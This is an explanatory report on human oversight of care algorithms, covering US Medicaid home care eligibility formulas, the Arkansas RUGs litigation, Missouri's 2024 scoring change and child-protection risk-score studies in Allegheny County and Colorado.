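# Human oversight of algorithmic decisions in rehabilitation and social care

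## What care algorithms decide and what it means to oversee them

Care agencies, insurers and local councils use software to help decide who gets help at home, how many days of rehabilitation an insurer will pay for and whose case needs attention first. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop that software, both in single cases and as a whole. A tool is any software that scores, classifies, predicts or writes something used in a decision about a client, the person who receives or applies for care, rehabilitation or support. Its result may be a score, a funding level, a predicted length of stay, a recommendation or a draft text. The reviewer is the professional or official who checks the result before or after it takes effect.

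Such tools are routine in the United States. About 3 million older and disabled people there use care services at home or in the community, according to *Algorithms used to determine Medicaid eligibility for home care vary widely* (Broderick, 2025), an article in the health news outlet STAT. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for most of this care. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), a study for the advocacy group Upturn, found that every state uses automated tools to help decide who is eligible. Adoption is patchier among British care homes and home care firms. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) notes that many providers do not yet use any AI.

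### What the tools decide

Some algorithms determine whether a client gets help and how much. American state agencies use them to judge whether an applicant needs an "institutional level of care", roughly the help that a nursing home would give, and each state writes its own definition. An assessor visits the applicant and uses a standard questionnaire to rate how much help they needed over the previous three days with tasks such as bathing. A formula then converts the ratings into a yes or a no. An applicant who passes may wait years for a place, and a separate calculation sets the hours of care. Australia also uses an algorithm to set funding levels for older people's home care. A wrong refusal can leave a client without help or push them into a nursing home. Medicaid must pay for nursing home care, but states can choose whether to fund most care at home, as Osman and colleagues explain.

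Other tools rank people who are already in the queue. Hirdes, Poss and Curtin-Telegdi (2008), in *The Method for Assigning Priority Levels (MAPLe)*, built an algorithm to help home care providers in Canada and elsewhere decide whose need is most urgent. It gives each client a level from 1 to 5, and a client whose level is set too low waits behind people in less need. The researchers had no direct measure of need, so they used proxies, which are recorded quantities that stand in for what matters. They looked for whatever predicted admission to a nursing home, distress in the family carer, or a judgement that the client would be better off living elsewhere. *A longitudinal study looking at and beyond care recipient health* describes these outcomes as indirect indicators of need.

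Child protection offices, police forces and care homes use tools that estimate the risk of harm. In the Basque Country, police officers and judges use a scale that rates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Some care homes install sensors that alert staff when a resident's movements or vital signs suggest a problem. Someone may be harmed if a tool misses a danger, and a false alarm may subject a family to an unwarranted investigation.

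Post-acute rehabilitation is the therapy and nursing that follow a hospital stay, in a facility or at home. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of US public health insurance for older people, insurers use software to predict how much of this care a patient will need. If the prediction is too short, payment can end before the patient is fit to manage alone. The prediction's influence on coverage decisions is disputed. In a statement published in Ross and Herman's reporting for STAT, the company naviHealth described its tool as a guide for providers and families and denied that it decided coverage. The Goldsmith Awards' summary of *Denied by AI*, the two reporters' series based on internal documents and court records, states instead that UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, used the predictions to refuse rehabilitation or cut it short.

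The newest tools are generative AI systems that care providers use to draft assessments and care plans. A false or generic sentence in a plan can directly affect how staff wash, feed or medicate the client. The Department of Health and Social Care says these tools could reduce paperwork and give staff more time with clients. It also says that evidence of truly personalised plans is limited so far, and that a member of care staff must review any plan for accuracy.

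### Fixed rules, predictions and generated text

A tool can shape a person's life without learning from data. Missouri's eligibility formula is a fixed-rule tool, meaning that it follows instructions people wrote in advance. According to Upturn's *Calculated Need* fact sheet, the formula uses a subset of answers from the interRAI Home Care assessment, a widely used questionnaire, and an applicant needs 18 points to be eligible. The same answers always give the same result, and anyone with the rules can work it out by hand. The reasons for the rules can be less clear. Incontinence weighs heavily in Mississippi's formula but counts for nothing in New Jersey's or Washington, DC's, and Emily Paul, who co-wrote *Calculated Need*, told Broderick that her team did not fully understand why.

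A statistical prediction uses the records of past clients to estimate what will happen to a new one. The estimate is based on people who resemble the client on the recorded items, but the client may differ from them in ways that nobody recorded. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2020), in *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the British government, warned that generalising from data can produce disproportionately high error rates for minorities when the data include few of their members. MAPLe has features of both a rule and a prediction, because its makers chose the items by analysing past outcomes but the finished algorithm assigns its five levels by set rules.

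Generative AI writes new text from a prompt, a recording or a case file. It does not produce a single number that can be compared with a threshold, and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one.

These differences change what a reviewer has to do. With a fixed rule, the reviewer checks that the answers on the form are right and that the rule makes sense for this person. With a prediction, the reviewer compares the client with the people in the data. With a draft, the reviewer checks each line against what the client said and what the worker saw. All of this is oversight. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, counts predefined rules as automated decision-making alongside machine learning.

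### Where people can step in

The EDPS gives most weight to checks made before a result takes effect, because a reviewer can then still prevent the harm. If a social worker corrects a care package before the letter goes out, the error never affects the client. Reviewers usually correct a result with an override, which replaces the tool's result with a different decision.

Once a decision has taken effect, people can correct it through a complaint, an appeal or an audit of old files, but someone has to notice the error and pursue it. By then the client may have gone weeks without care.

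Oversight of the tool as a whole deals with faults that no single file reveals. Missouri published a draft of its revised eligibility formula for public comment, and Upturn worked with local advocates to audit it. According to Paul's account in Broderick, 66% of the currently eligible people in their sample would have lost eligibility. State officials said they had not intended this and changed the formula. When they put it into use, they expected 8% to 9% to lose eligibility. A reviewer looking at one applicant's file would have seen only that the person had too few points. Disparities, which are differences between groups in how often they receive a given decision or suffer a given error, also show up only when someone counts across many cases.

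Whoever oversees the whole tool also needs to be able to withdraw it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets overseers halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without reprisal. It adds that a system which needs frequent human correction to avoid harm is defectively designed and should not be used until its makers have fixed it.

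### Consistency against individual judgement

Care decisions and their oversight involve a tension between consistency and individual judgement. Consistency means treating like cases alike, so that a client's hours of care do not depend on which assessor they get. Individual judgement means responding to facts that no form covers. For instance, a questionnaire about the last three days gives little information about a client whose illness fluctuates and whose worst days were the week before.

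The political scientist Michael Lipsky described this tension in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), long before the present tools existed. He studied teachers, police officers, social workers and other officials who deal with the public in person, and argued that their individual decisions add up to the policy citizens experience, whatever the legislature wrote. These workers have discretion, the room that law and policy leave a professional to fit a decision to the person. Lipsky argued that discretion persists partly because many situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and others call for sensitive observation of the person concerned. It also supports workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that the worker in front of them can help. Adding rules does not necessarily remove discretion, since officials with an encyclopedic rulebook have to choose which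 rules to enforce. Lipsky also wrote that the public wants "not only impartiality from its public agencies but also compassion for special circumstances".

Lipsky acknowledged that large caseloads force front-line workers to process people in bulk and that, at worst, they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. His book predates decades of tighter management. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, which draws on research on teachers and social workers, finds that professionals now have much less influence over the rules of their own work than he described.

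*Budgeting Discretion (2026)* shows one way to measure discretion in homelessness services, where caseworkers can override a default assignment and move a client from an emergency shelter to scarce transitional housing, or the reverse. The researchers fit a decision tree, at most four levels deep, to past assignments and treat its prediction for client *i*, *P<sub>i</sub>*, as what a typical caseworker would do. They record an act of discretion whenever the actual decision, *A<sub>i</sub>*, differs from *P<sub>i</sub>*. This count alone doesn't show whether a departure from usual practice was thoughtful or careless.

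The reason agencies give most openly for limiting assessors' discretion is that it leads to uneven decisions. Assessors in Arkansas could once assign as many hours of care as they thought necessary. When the state introduced an algorithm, it defended the change by saying the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Recipients replied that they had seen little evidence of such bias.

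Critics such as Osman and colleagues argue that eligibility formulas exist to control access and spending rather than to measure need. They write as campaigners for universal care, but official records support part of their case. Minutes from Nebraska show that vendors told the state agency its formula was more generous than other states' and asked whether it wanted to tighten it. The agency declined, preferring to accept more people rather than miss some who needed the service. Formulas can therefore be used to limit spending, though not every agency uses them that way.

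Software that shortens assessments or paperwork is also attractive to services that cannot fill their posts. *State Policy Choices About Medicaid Home and Community-Based Services Amid the Pandemic*, by the American health policy research organisation KFF, describes a shortage of care workers that predates Covid-19.

Clients may need discretion because they often have nowhere else to go. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation made this point about public services generally and concluded that sensitivity to a person's unique circumstances will remain a human task. It also found the evidence unclear on whether algorithms are more or less biased than the human decisions they replace. Consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. A formula that leaves out incontinence, for example, treats all incontinent applicants alike but misses that need every time.

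### What a reviewer needs

Giving a reviewer the right to override an algorithm's result does not guarantee oversight. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's result even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that reliable tools make this bias more likely, because a person who regularly sees correct results has good reason to turn to other work and then misses the rare error. People also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct results. The EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one when the reviewer accepts a result mainly because a computer produced it. The same concern underlies the legal idea of meaningful human involvement.

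Sterz and colleagues propose that oversight is effective if and only if the person in charge meets four conditions:

- causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do;
- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, a real wish to reduce the risk.

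How much causal power, epistemic access and self-control a reviewer needs depends on the setting. Together, these three conditions also make the reviewer morally responsible for the outcome, so the paper's definition of effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An agency therefore cannot fairly blame a reviewer to whom it gave neither the power nor the knowledge to act.

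In a care office, these conditions mean that a reviewer needs information, competence, time, authority and a reason to use that authority. The information includes the grounds for the tool's result and the facts about the client that the tool never received. Competence means knowing both the field of care and the tool's typical failures. A reviewer with seconds per case cannot look for contrary evidence, so the EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift and no other duties during review. It also includes writing the authority to override into the job description.

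Poland's public employment service shows how these can fail together. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support, and its advisers were formally allowed to change the category. According to the EDPS, the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and the display made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

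People with the power to correct an algorithm's decision may still lack a reason to use it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had declared and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them on without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices and gave less weight to their accuracy. Paperwork can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful result stand when they fear they could not justify changing it.

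## How an assessment becomes a number of care hours, and where it goes wrong

To correct a home care decision, a reviewer has to find the step where it went wrong. A typical American decision has five steps: an interview, a set of coded answers, a scoring rule, a threshold or tier, and a number of hours. Different errors occur at each step, and the client's file shows only some of them.

### From interview to hours

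In Missouri, an assessor works through the interRAI Home Care questionnaire of more than 250 questions with the client. Important facts can go missing because a client may be too embarrassed to mention incontinence or may describe a good day. Legal Services of Eastern Missouri and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Toolkit for Providers and Participants to Understand Missouri's New Eligibility Process* (2024) advises clients to describe the help they needed on their worst day in the period the assessor asks about. It adds that people may still need help with a task they can do alone only with pain or at some risk.

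The assessor then turns the answers into codes. For everyday tasks such as bathing, the scale runs from 0 (independent) through setup help, supervision, and limited, extensive and maximal assistance to 6 (total dependence). A client who says "I manage" may mean that she washes at the sink because she cannot climb into the bath, in which case an assessor who records a 0 has misunderstood her. An item's definition can also differ from its everyday meaning. In Arkansas, which used a similar questionnaire, "eating" meant getting food and drink into the mouth and did not include preparing a meal, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for clients by the lawyers who sued the state. A client who could feed herself but could not cook would count as independent in eating.

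Next, a scoring rule converts the codes into points. Missouri's rule uses 39 of the questions, sorts them into 12 categories and applies if/then statements that add points for particular answers. The other 200 or so answers don't affect eligibility, although staff use some of them later to write the care plan. A rule can leave out a need, as New Jersey's leaves out incontinence. It can also rely on a poor proxy. Missouri's rule counts rehabilitation services, and the toolkit advises clients who missed a weekly session just before the assessment to say so, presumably because the record would otherwise understate their need for therapy. A programming mistake can also make the software calculate something other than the written rule.

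The points then decide whether the client passes a threshold or which tier they enter. A client near Missouri's 18-point threshold can lose all of their home care because of a single misjudged answer. Officials can also move a threshold to save money. Missouri's legislature did so in 2017, according to *Missourians with disabilities and seniors could lose at-home care*, a Missouri Independent article republished by the local radio station KBIA.

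The last step sets the hours. Missouri's staff do this task by task, multiplying the minutes per day by the days per week and adding up the results. Schaefer and Keller (2025), in *Home and Community Based Services Updates*, a presentation by two state officials, give a sample plan with eight tasks:

| Task | Minutes per day | Days per week | Minutes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 30 | 7 | 210 |
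| Toileting | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| Meals | 45 | 5 | 225 |
| Laundry | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Cleaning the kitchen | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Taking out rubbish | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Catheter hygiene | 15 | 7 | 105 |
| Medication | 15 | 7 | 105 |

The total is 915 minutes, or 15 hours and 15 minutes a week. If someone enters five days of bathing for a client who needs seven, the client loses an hour a week. Because the plan lists every task, the client and the reviewer can at least see that the missing hour came from bathing. The method Arkansas used did not allow this.

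### How Arkansas took the decision away from nurses

ARChoices is Arkansas's Medicaid home care programme for older people and younger adults with physical disabilities. Until 2013, a state nurse visited each applicant, asked roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of care they would get each week, up to about 50. The state then introduced ArPath, a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours.

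That changed in January 2016. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal government had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate care. The state chose Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs), a set of algorithms that sorted clients by their ArPath answers into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas reports that the department set those numbers itself and later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

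Nurses still asked the questions and chose the code for each answer, but they could no longer change the hours, even when they could see that a client needed more help than the group allowed. Their professional judgement affected the outcome only through the codes they entered, and they did not know how the algorithm would use those codes.

In May 2016 the department found that 47% of clients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. One of them was Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. The state halved her hours although her needs had not changed, according to a summary of *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. Most of the roughly 100 people who came to Legal Aid had received at least 40 hours a week and lost 20% to 60% of those hours. People with large cuts are more likely to look for a lawyer, so these figures do not describe the average client. Some clients gained hours, but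 the department published no data on how large the gains or losses were and did not regularly count the people affected.

*Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a partisan account by the lawyer who led the campaign against the tool, says the cuts left people lying in their own waste, getting bed sores because nobody turned them, and missing medical appointments. Deep cuts may also fail to save money, because a cut that forces a client into a nursing home is likely to cost the state more than it saves. The department itself estimated the average total cost at about $18,200 for an ARChoices client, compared with $50,100 for someone in a nursing home or other institution.

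### How the errors came to light

Some of the cuts were wrong even by the tool's own rules. During the lawsuits, the clients' lawyers found that the company running the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy. This lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). In a 2016 federal trial, the founder of the RUGs system got a different result from the state's software for the same client.

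Probably nobody in the department could have caught these mistakes. The director of the division that ran the programme and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm, could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. A client who appealed would have faced officials who could not check the result they were reporting.

The written rules also had flaws that would affect care even if the software worked exactly as its designers intended. A Guardian article quoted in Slashdot's *When a Wildly Irrational Algorithm Makes Crucial Healthcare Decisions* says that a single point, such as one for a fever in the last three days, could make a huge difference. Nurses assessed each client once a year, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. A brief illness in the week of the visit could therefore affect care for many months,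 while a client with the same lasting disability and no fever could get less.

### What the courts decided

The clients won because the state had not properly explained the change, either to them or to the public. In the first lawsuit, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the federal judge, Marshall (2016), declined to ban the ArPath questionnaire. After a three-day trial that October, Marshall ruled that the state had not given Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old client, adequate notice of how it now determined her hours. Jacobs lost her other claim, that the state lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning rules definite enough for people to know what decides their case. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) presented the ruling as relief for more than 7,000 people.

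Seven clients sued again in state court in January 2017, arguing that the department had told the public too little about RUGs when it adopted the rule. They alleged that their hours had fallen by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of the first appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In February the court temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven clients and cutting their hours under RUGs. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order.

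On 14 May 2018 the trial court extended the ban to every client in the state, so the department could not use RUGs to set hours until it had properly adopted the rule. The court found that the department's public notice had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the new method. The department responded with an emergency rule, but the trial court blocked it and held the department in contempt. The Supreme Court later reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of the ban, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

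The department introduced a new rule on 1 October 2018, and the trial court accepted it and lifted the ban. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Womack (2019), writing for the Supreme Court, therefore dismissed the state's appeal as moot and declined to decide how much public notice the law requires.

As the lawyer recounts, a court stopped the state from using the algorithm. The 2018 order did so because the state had not given proper public notice. The rulings set no standard of accuracy for care formulas, so the state was free to adopt another.

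It did so in January 2019. *Elder v. Putnam*, a document from a later lawsuit, explains that a nurse employed by the company Optum now asks the questions and an algorithm places the client in an eligibility tier. The department then allocates services through an individual plan. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the same lawyer's account of this period, says the new system classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a lawsuit by three disabled clients (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

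### Missouri's change of October 2024

Missouri had more warning of its errors because it published its new formula and tested it alongside the old one. The old system dated from 1982. Applicants could score 3, 6 or 9 points in each of nine categories, according to training slides by Schaefer (2024), who directs the state's home care programme. Slides on the website of ADvancing States, an association of state agencies for ageing and disability, show that the score needed to qualify rose from 18 to 21 points and then, in 2017, to 24. Schaefer told care providers that after the 2017 changes, some of the people who most needed services no longer qualified.

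The state therefore designed a new scoring rule. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services said the rule was meant to measure need rather than symptoms. It combines points with "triggers", characteristics that automatically make a client eligible. The new 18-point threshold can't be compared directly with the old threshold of 24 because the two scales count different things.

From autumn 2021 until September 2024, assessors calculated both scores and a client could qualify on either. The state had accepted federal pandemic funds on condition that it kept the old criteria. In an August 2024 memo, *9817 ARPA Maintenance of Effort Lifted*, the official in charge announced that the condition had ended (Highland, 2024). From 1 October, only the new score counted.

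That week a spokesperson for the department said that 7,818 people were at risk of losing their home care over the following year. This was about 11% of the roughly 68,000 people on the programme each month, more than the 8% to 9% reported by Broderick. The spokesperson also said that 7,708 people had gained eligibility under the new rule since 2021. The two numbers nearly cancel out, which shows that the total can stay stable even when there is a large change in who gets care. One person at risk was a 70-year-old woman with no family nearby who had had a stroke, weighed under 100 pounds and received 40 hours of help a week. Legal Services of Eastern Missouri said she would become ineligible at her next review.

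Because both scores ran at once, providers could see which clients would fail the new one before anyone lost care. Jennifer Gundy, whose organisation supports 370 people in southwest Missouri, expected 18% of them to lose eligibility and said most of that group would still need help. She had been raising this with the state for about two years. The comparison ended when the state switched to the new score. Keller (2024) told staff in *Web Tool and HCBS MAA Updates for HCBS* that the state would disable the old score and remove the questions it no longer needed.

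The figure of 7,818 was a forecast, and later Medicaid losses make the actual effect of the new score hard to isolate. KCUR's *Missouri dropped hundreds of thousands of Medicaid patients because of paperwork problems* (2026) reports that more than 333,000 Missourians lost Medicaid between January 2025 and February 2026, nearly 92% of them over matters such as missing forms, without any finding that they no longer qualified. The home care programme requires Medicaid, so even a client with a high score could lose care this way. A fall in client numbers would therefore not show how many people the scoring rule had excluded.

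The state also changed how it calculates hours for people who remain eligible. Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Home and Community Based Services Notice* told clients that a new computer system would add up the time for each task more accurately. Schaefer and Keller acknowledged in autumn 2025 that the total "may lower for some" but said plans would still reflect the needs identified during care planning. If the old total was too high, the new one corrects an error, but the client still gets fewer hours with no change in need. Only comparing the two calculations can show whether the reduction is right.

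### Two clients with the same score

A correct calculation can still produce a poor decision. Suppose a form rates bathing, dressing, using the toilet and moving around the home from 0 to 6 each. Ruth and Daniel both score 4 for bathing, 3 for dressing, 2 for using the toilet and 3 for moving around, a total of 12 points each. The rule gives 7 hours of care a week for 5 to 9 points, 14 hours for 10 to 14 points, and 21 hours for 15 or more.

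Both clients get 14 hours. This is enough for Ruth, whose daughter lives with her and does the cooking. Daniel lives alone, has diabetes and poor eyesight, and cannot safely cook or measure his insulin. The form has no question about meals or medication. If he needs 45 minutes of help with meals and 15 minutes with medication every day, he is 7 hours a week short.

A reviewer with the power to change the hours could give Daniel 21. A nurse in the position of those in Arkansas could do so only by adding three points for difficulties he does not have, so she would have to choose between keeping his record accurate and getting him adequate care.

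Suppose the agency improves the rule by adding three points for diabetes. Daniel should now get 15 points and 21 hours. The assessor records his diabetes, but a programmer has left the change out of the software. His file still shows 12 points and 14 hours, and a reviewer who does not know the rule has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Where a reviewer can find each error

| Error | Example | Where to look |
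|---|---|---|
| Contradictory entry | The form rates walking as independent, but a hospital letter reports repeated falls | The file |
| Misread answer | "I manage" becomes a 0 for bathing | A meeting with the client or their carer |
| Omitted fact | Daniel's need for help with meals and insulin | A meeting with the client or their carer |
| Poor proxy | A missed therapy session makes the need for therapy look smaller | The written rule and the client's circumstances |
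| Coding mistake | The software ignores diabetes | The code, or a fresh calculation from the written rule |
| Threshold chosen to fit a budget | Officials raise the pass mark although clients' needs have not changed | Records of how officials chose the number |

A file review works best when the file includes evidence from outside the assessment, such as medical records or notes from care workers. If the file contains only the coded answers and the result, the reviewer can't tell a misread answer from a correct one. Meeting the client can reveal the misreading, and it is often the only way to learn about a need the form doesn't cover.

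A reviewer who meets the client might notice that the hours seem too low, but could not tell from the meeting whether the cause was the rule or a coding mistake. Reading the code can settle this, and where the rule is public, so can recalculating the score by hand or with a separate program. The Missouri Code of State Regulations (2024) includes the state's algorithm, and care providers have built a spreadsheet that applies it. *HCBS PreScreen Instructions* (2022) tells providers to score every prospective client in advance, so that they have evidence if a state assessor later finds the person ineligible. When the two scores differ, comparing the answers line by line shows whether the assessor recorded different answers or the software calculated a different score from the same answers.

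Reviewers cannot tell from the code alone whether a threshold or an allotment of hours is reasonable. To judge whether 14 hours is enough for a given tier, they also need the data and policy decisions behind the figure. In Arkansas, the department had lost that data, so nobody could check whether the hours for any of the 23 groups had ever matched what people in them needed.

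## How well professionals catch wrong results

A reviewer with the right file and the power to change a result can still miss an error or overrule a result that was right. Whether review improves decisions depends on how often each happens. Some of the best evidence comes from child protection workers, and therapists who treat stroke patients have taken part in smaller experiments.

### When review reduces errors

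Checking results is a detection task, in which the reviewer has to pick out a few wrong results from many right ones. Three quantities describe how well this goes:

- the hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong results that the reviewer overrides;
- the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of right results that the reviewer overrides by mistake;
- *e* is the share of results that were wrong before anyone checked them.

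If every justified override leads to the right decision, review removes *H* × *e* errors per result and adds *F* × (1 − *e*). It reduces errors only when

*H* × *e* > *F* × (1 − *e*).

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and the reviewer has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%. She repairs 60 of the wrong results but spoils 90 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, even though she catches most of the errors and leaves nine out of ten right results alone. The same reviewer would improve a worse tool and do more damage to a better one:

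| Wrong results per 1,000 | Repaired | Spoiled | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | False alarm rate at which review stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 80% | 84% | 15% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 90% | 87% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 95% | 88.5% | 3.2% |

*Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) describes a system that assessed arm function after a stroke with 94.2% accuracy. A reviewer who caught 60% of its errors would improve the results only if they wrongly changed fewer than 3.7% of its correct assessments.

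Telling reviewers to override more often doesn't solve the problem, because a more suspicious reviewer usually overrides more right results as well as more wrong ones. To raise *H* without raising *F*, the reviewer needs a way to tell wrong results from right ones, such as a fact the tool never received. Counting overrides doesn't show whether reviewers are telling them apart. In the first example, the agency would see 150 overrides but couldn't tell that 90 of them were mistakes.

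The formula also assumes that the reviewer replaces a wrong result with the right one. This is reasonable for a yes-or-no decision but optimistic for hours of care. A reviewer might notice that 14 hours are too few for Daniel, who cannot safely cook or measure his insulin, but raise them only to 16 when he needs 21. If only four in five justified overrides reach the right decision, the 60 repairs in the example fall to 48.

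### When one kind of error does more harm

An accuracy figure counts all errors equally, but in care a missed need is often worse than an unneeded service. Suppose a missed need does five times as much harm, and the reviewer from the example checks 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. Before review, the 100 missed needs add up to 500 units of harm. After review, 40 missed needs remain (200 units) and 90 people receive a service they don't need (90 units). The total falls to 290, so clients are better off even though accuracy has dropped. With these rates, reviewing refusals is worthwhile whenever a missed need does more than 1.5 times the harm of an unneeded service.

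If the same reviewer checks 1,000 approvals instead, her review increases the harm. Before it, the 100 wrong approvals cause 100 units of harm. She withdraws 60 of them but also takes help away from 90 people who need it, which raises the total to 490. An agency that considers missed needs the worse error therefore has good reason to check refusals more readily than approvals.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that in child protection, a missed danger can end in a child's death, while an investigation burdens the family. No formula can settle how many unneeded investigations are acceptable to avoid missing one danger.

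### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania records about 15,000 calls a year to its child protection hotline, too many to investigate. Call screeners decide which reports to close and which to "screen in", which means an investigator visits the family. In August 2016 the county began giving screeners a risk score to help them decide.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the software, which used county records on everyone connected with a call, including earlier child protection contact, welfare benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. One model estimated the probability that a child would be placed outside the home, and another the probability of a further call about the child. The software converted these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest score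 for any child in the report.

If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screener also saw a "mandatory screen-in" label, but could still close the report with a supervisor's approval. The screen showed neither the reasons for the score nor the data behind it, but screeners knew what the caller had reported and could look up the family's records.

Another call to the hotline is a weak sign that a child is in danger. Allegheny County later stopped predicting such calls because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a review by the county's human services department. The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) reports that an improved version of the tool, with a different target outcome and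 display, came into use in December 2018.

### What screeners did with faulty scores

A technical fault in the tool's first version created an experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. Some database queries returned zeros instead of the real figures, so the tool calculated scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and checked whether screeners had treated the wrong ones differently.

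The analysis covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced. It excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families with an open investigation, since screeners had no choice in those cases.

Screeners were good at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations mostly supported these decisions. Among the investigated families in that range, the agency accepted for services more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

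Scores that were too high were harder to catch. Screeners were less likely to investigate families with overestimated scores, but only when the score was in the highest range. They chose not to investigate 34% of all reports with a mandatory label and 43% of those labeled by mistake.

A screener can be right to override a correctly calculated score and close a report, because the allegation may not justify an investigation. Treating 43% as the hit rate would therefore judge screeners too harshly. On that reading, the false alarm rate would be somewhat below 34%, and review would reduce errors only if roughly 40% or more of the labels were wrong.

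The study also cannot show whether screeners noticed that a score was wrong or gave it little weight. They screened in families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This would be expected if they relied on the call and the records. But they did not ignore the tool altogether. After its introduction, the share of these high-risk families they screened in rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed around 45%.

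The screeners had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed, an advantage that later recruits may lack. The researchers could not say whether people who started work with the score in front of them would do as well. They also counted a score as wrong only if it differed from the one the model should have given, but a correctly calculated score can still be a poor guide to a child's safety.

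### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to children when workers could see a risk score. Their trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned whether the team could see a household's score, which rated from 1 to 20 the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. A household kept the same assignment if someone reported it again.

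The model had an "area under the curve" of 0.76, meaning that 76% of the time it gave a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care a higher risk score than a randomly chosen child who did not. It used the family's history but no information about the new allegation. Workers could ignore the score, but according to their notes, they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

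The researchers then followed the children's hospital visits, because child protection records include only harm that somebody reports. They combined six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect into one index. Children whose teams could see the score did 0.05 standard deviations better on this index (*p* = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, although this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.068). In an earlier abstract, Grimon and Mills put this reduction at 29%.

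Workers achieved this without investigating more families or concentrating on those with high scores. They appear to have chosen better within each level of risk. When the team had seen the score, children in the families it decided not to investigate later came to less harm, and workers found injuries more often in the families they did investigate. Their meeting notes also mention custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often when the score was available. Grimon and Mills think a quick summary of the family's history left workers more time to consider the current allegation.

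The trial did not record whether individual scores were wrong, so it cannot show how often teams caught wrong ones. The closest evidence comes from children who had the highest possible score, 20, but whose families the team decided not to investigate. When teams worked without the tool, such children later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had seen the score and still decided not to investigate, the index was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. This suggests that most of these overrides were sound, and that forcing teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have added little.

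Grimon and Mills also estimated how well the tool would have done alone, assuming that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. Some of their other assumptions favoured the tool, such as that no child would have been worse off without an investigation that workers had carried out. Workers using the tool still did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's claim that people and algorithm together would outperform automation therefore has less support than its finding that the tool helped the workers.

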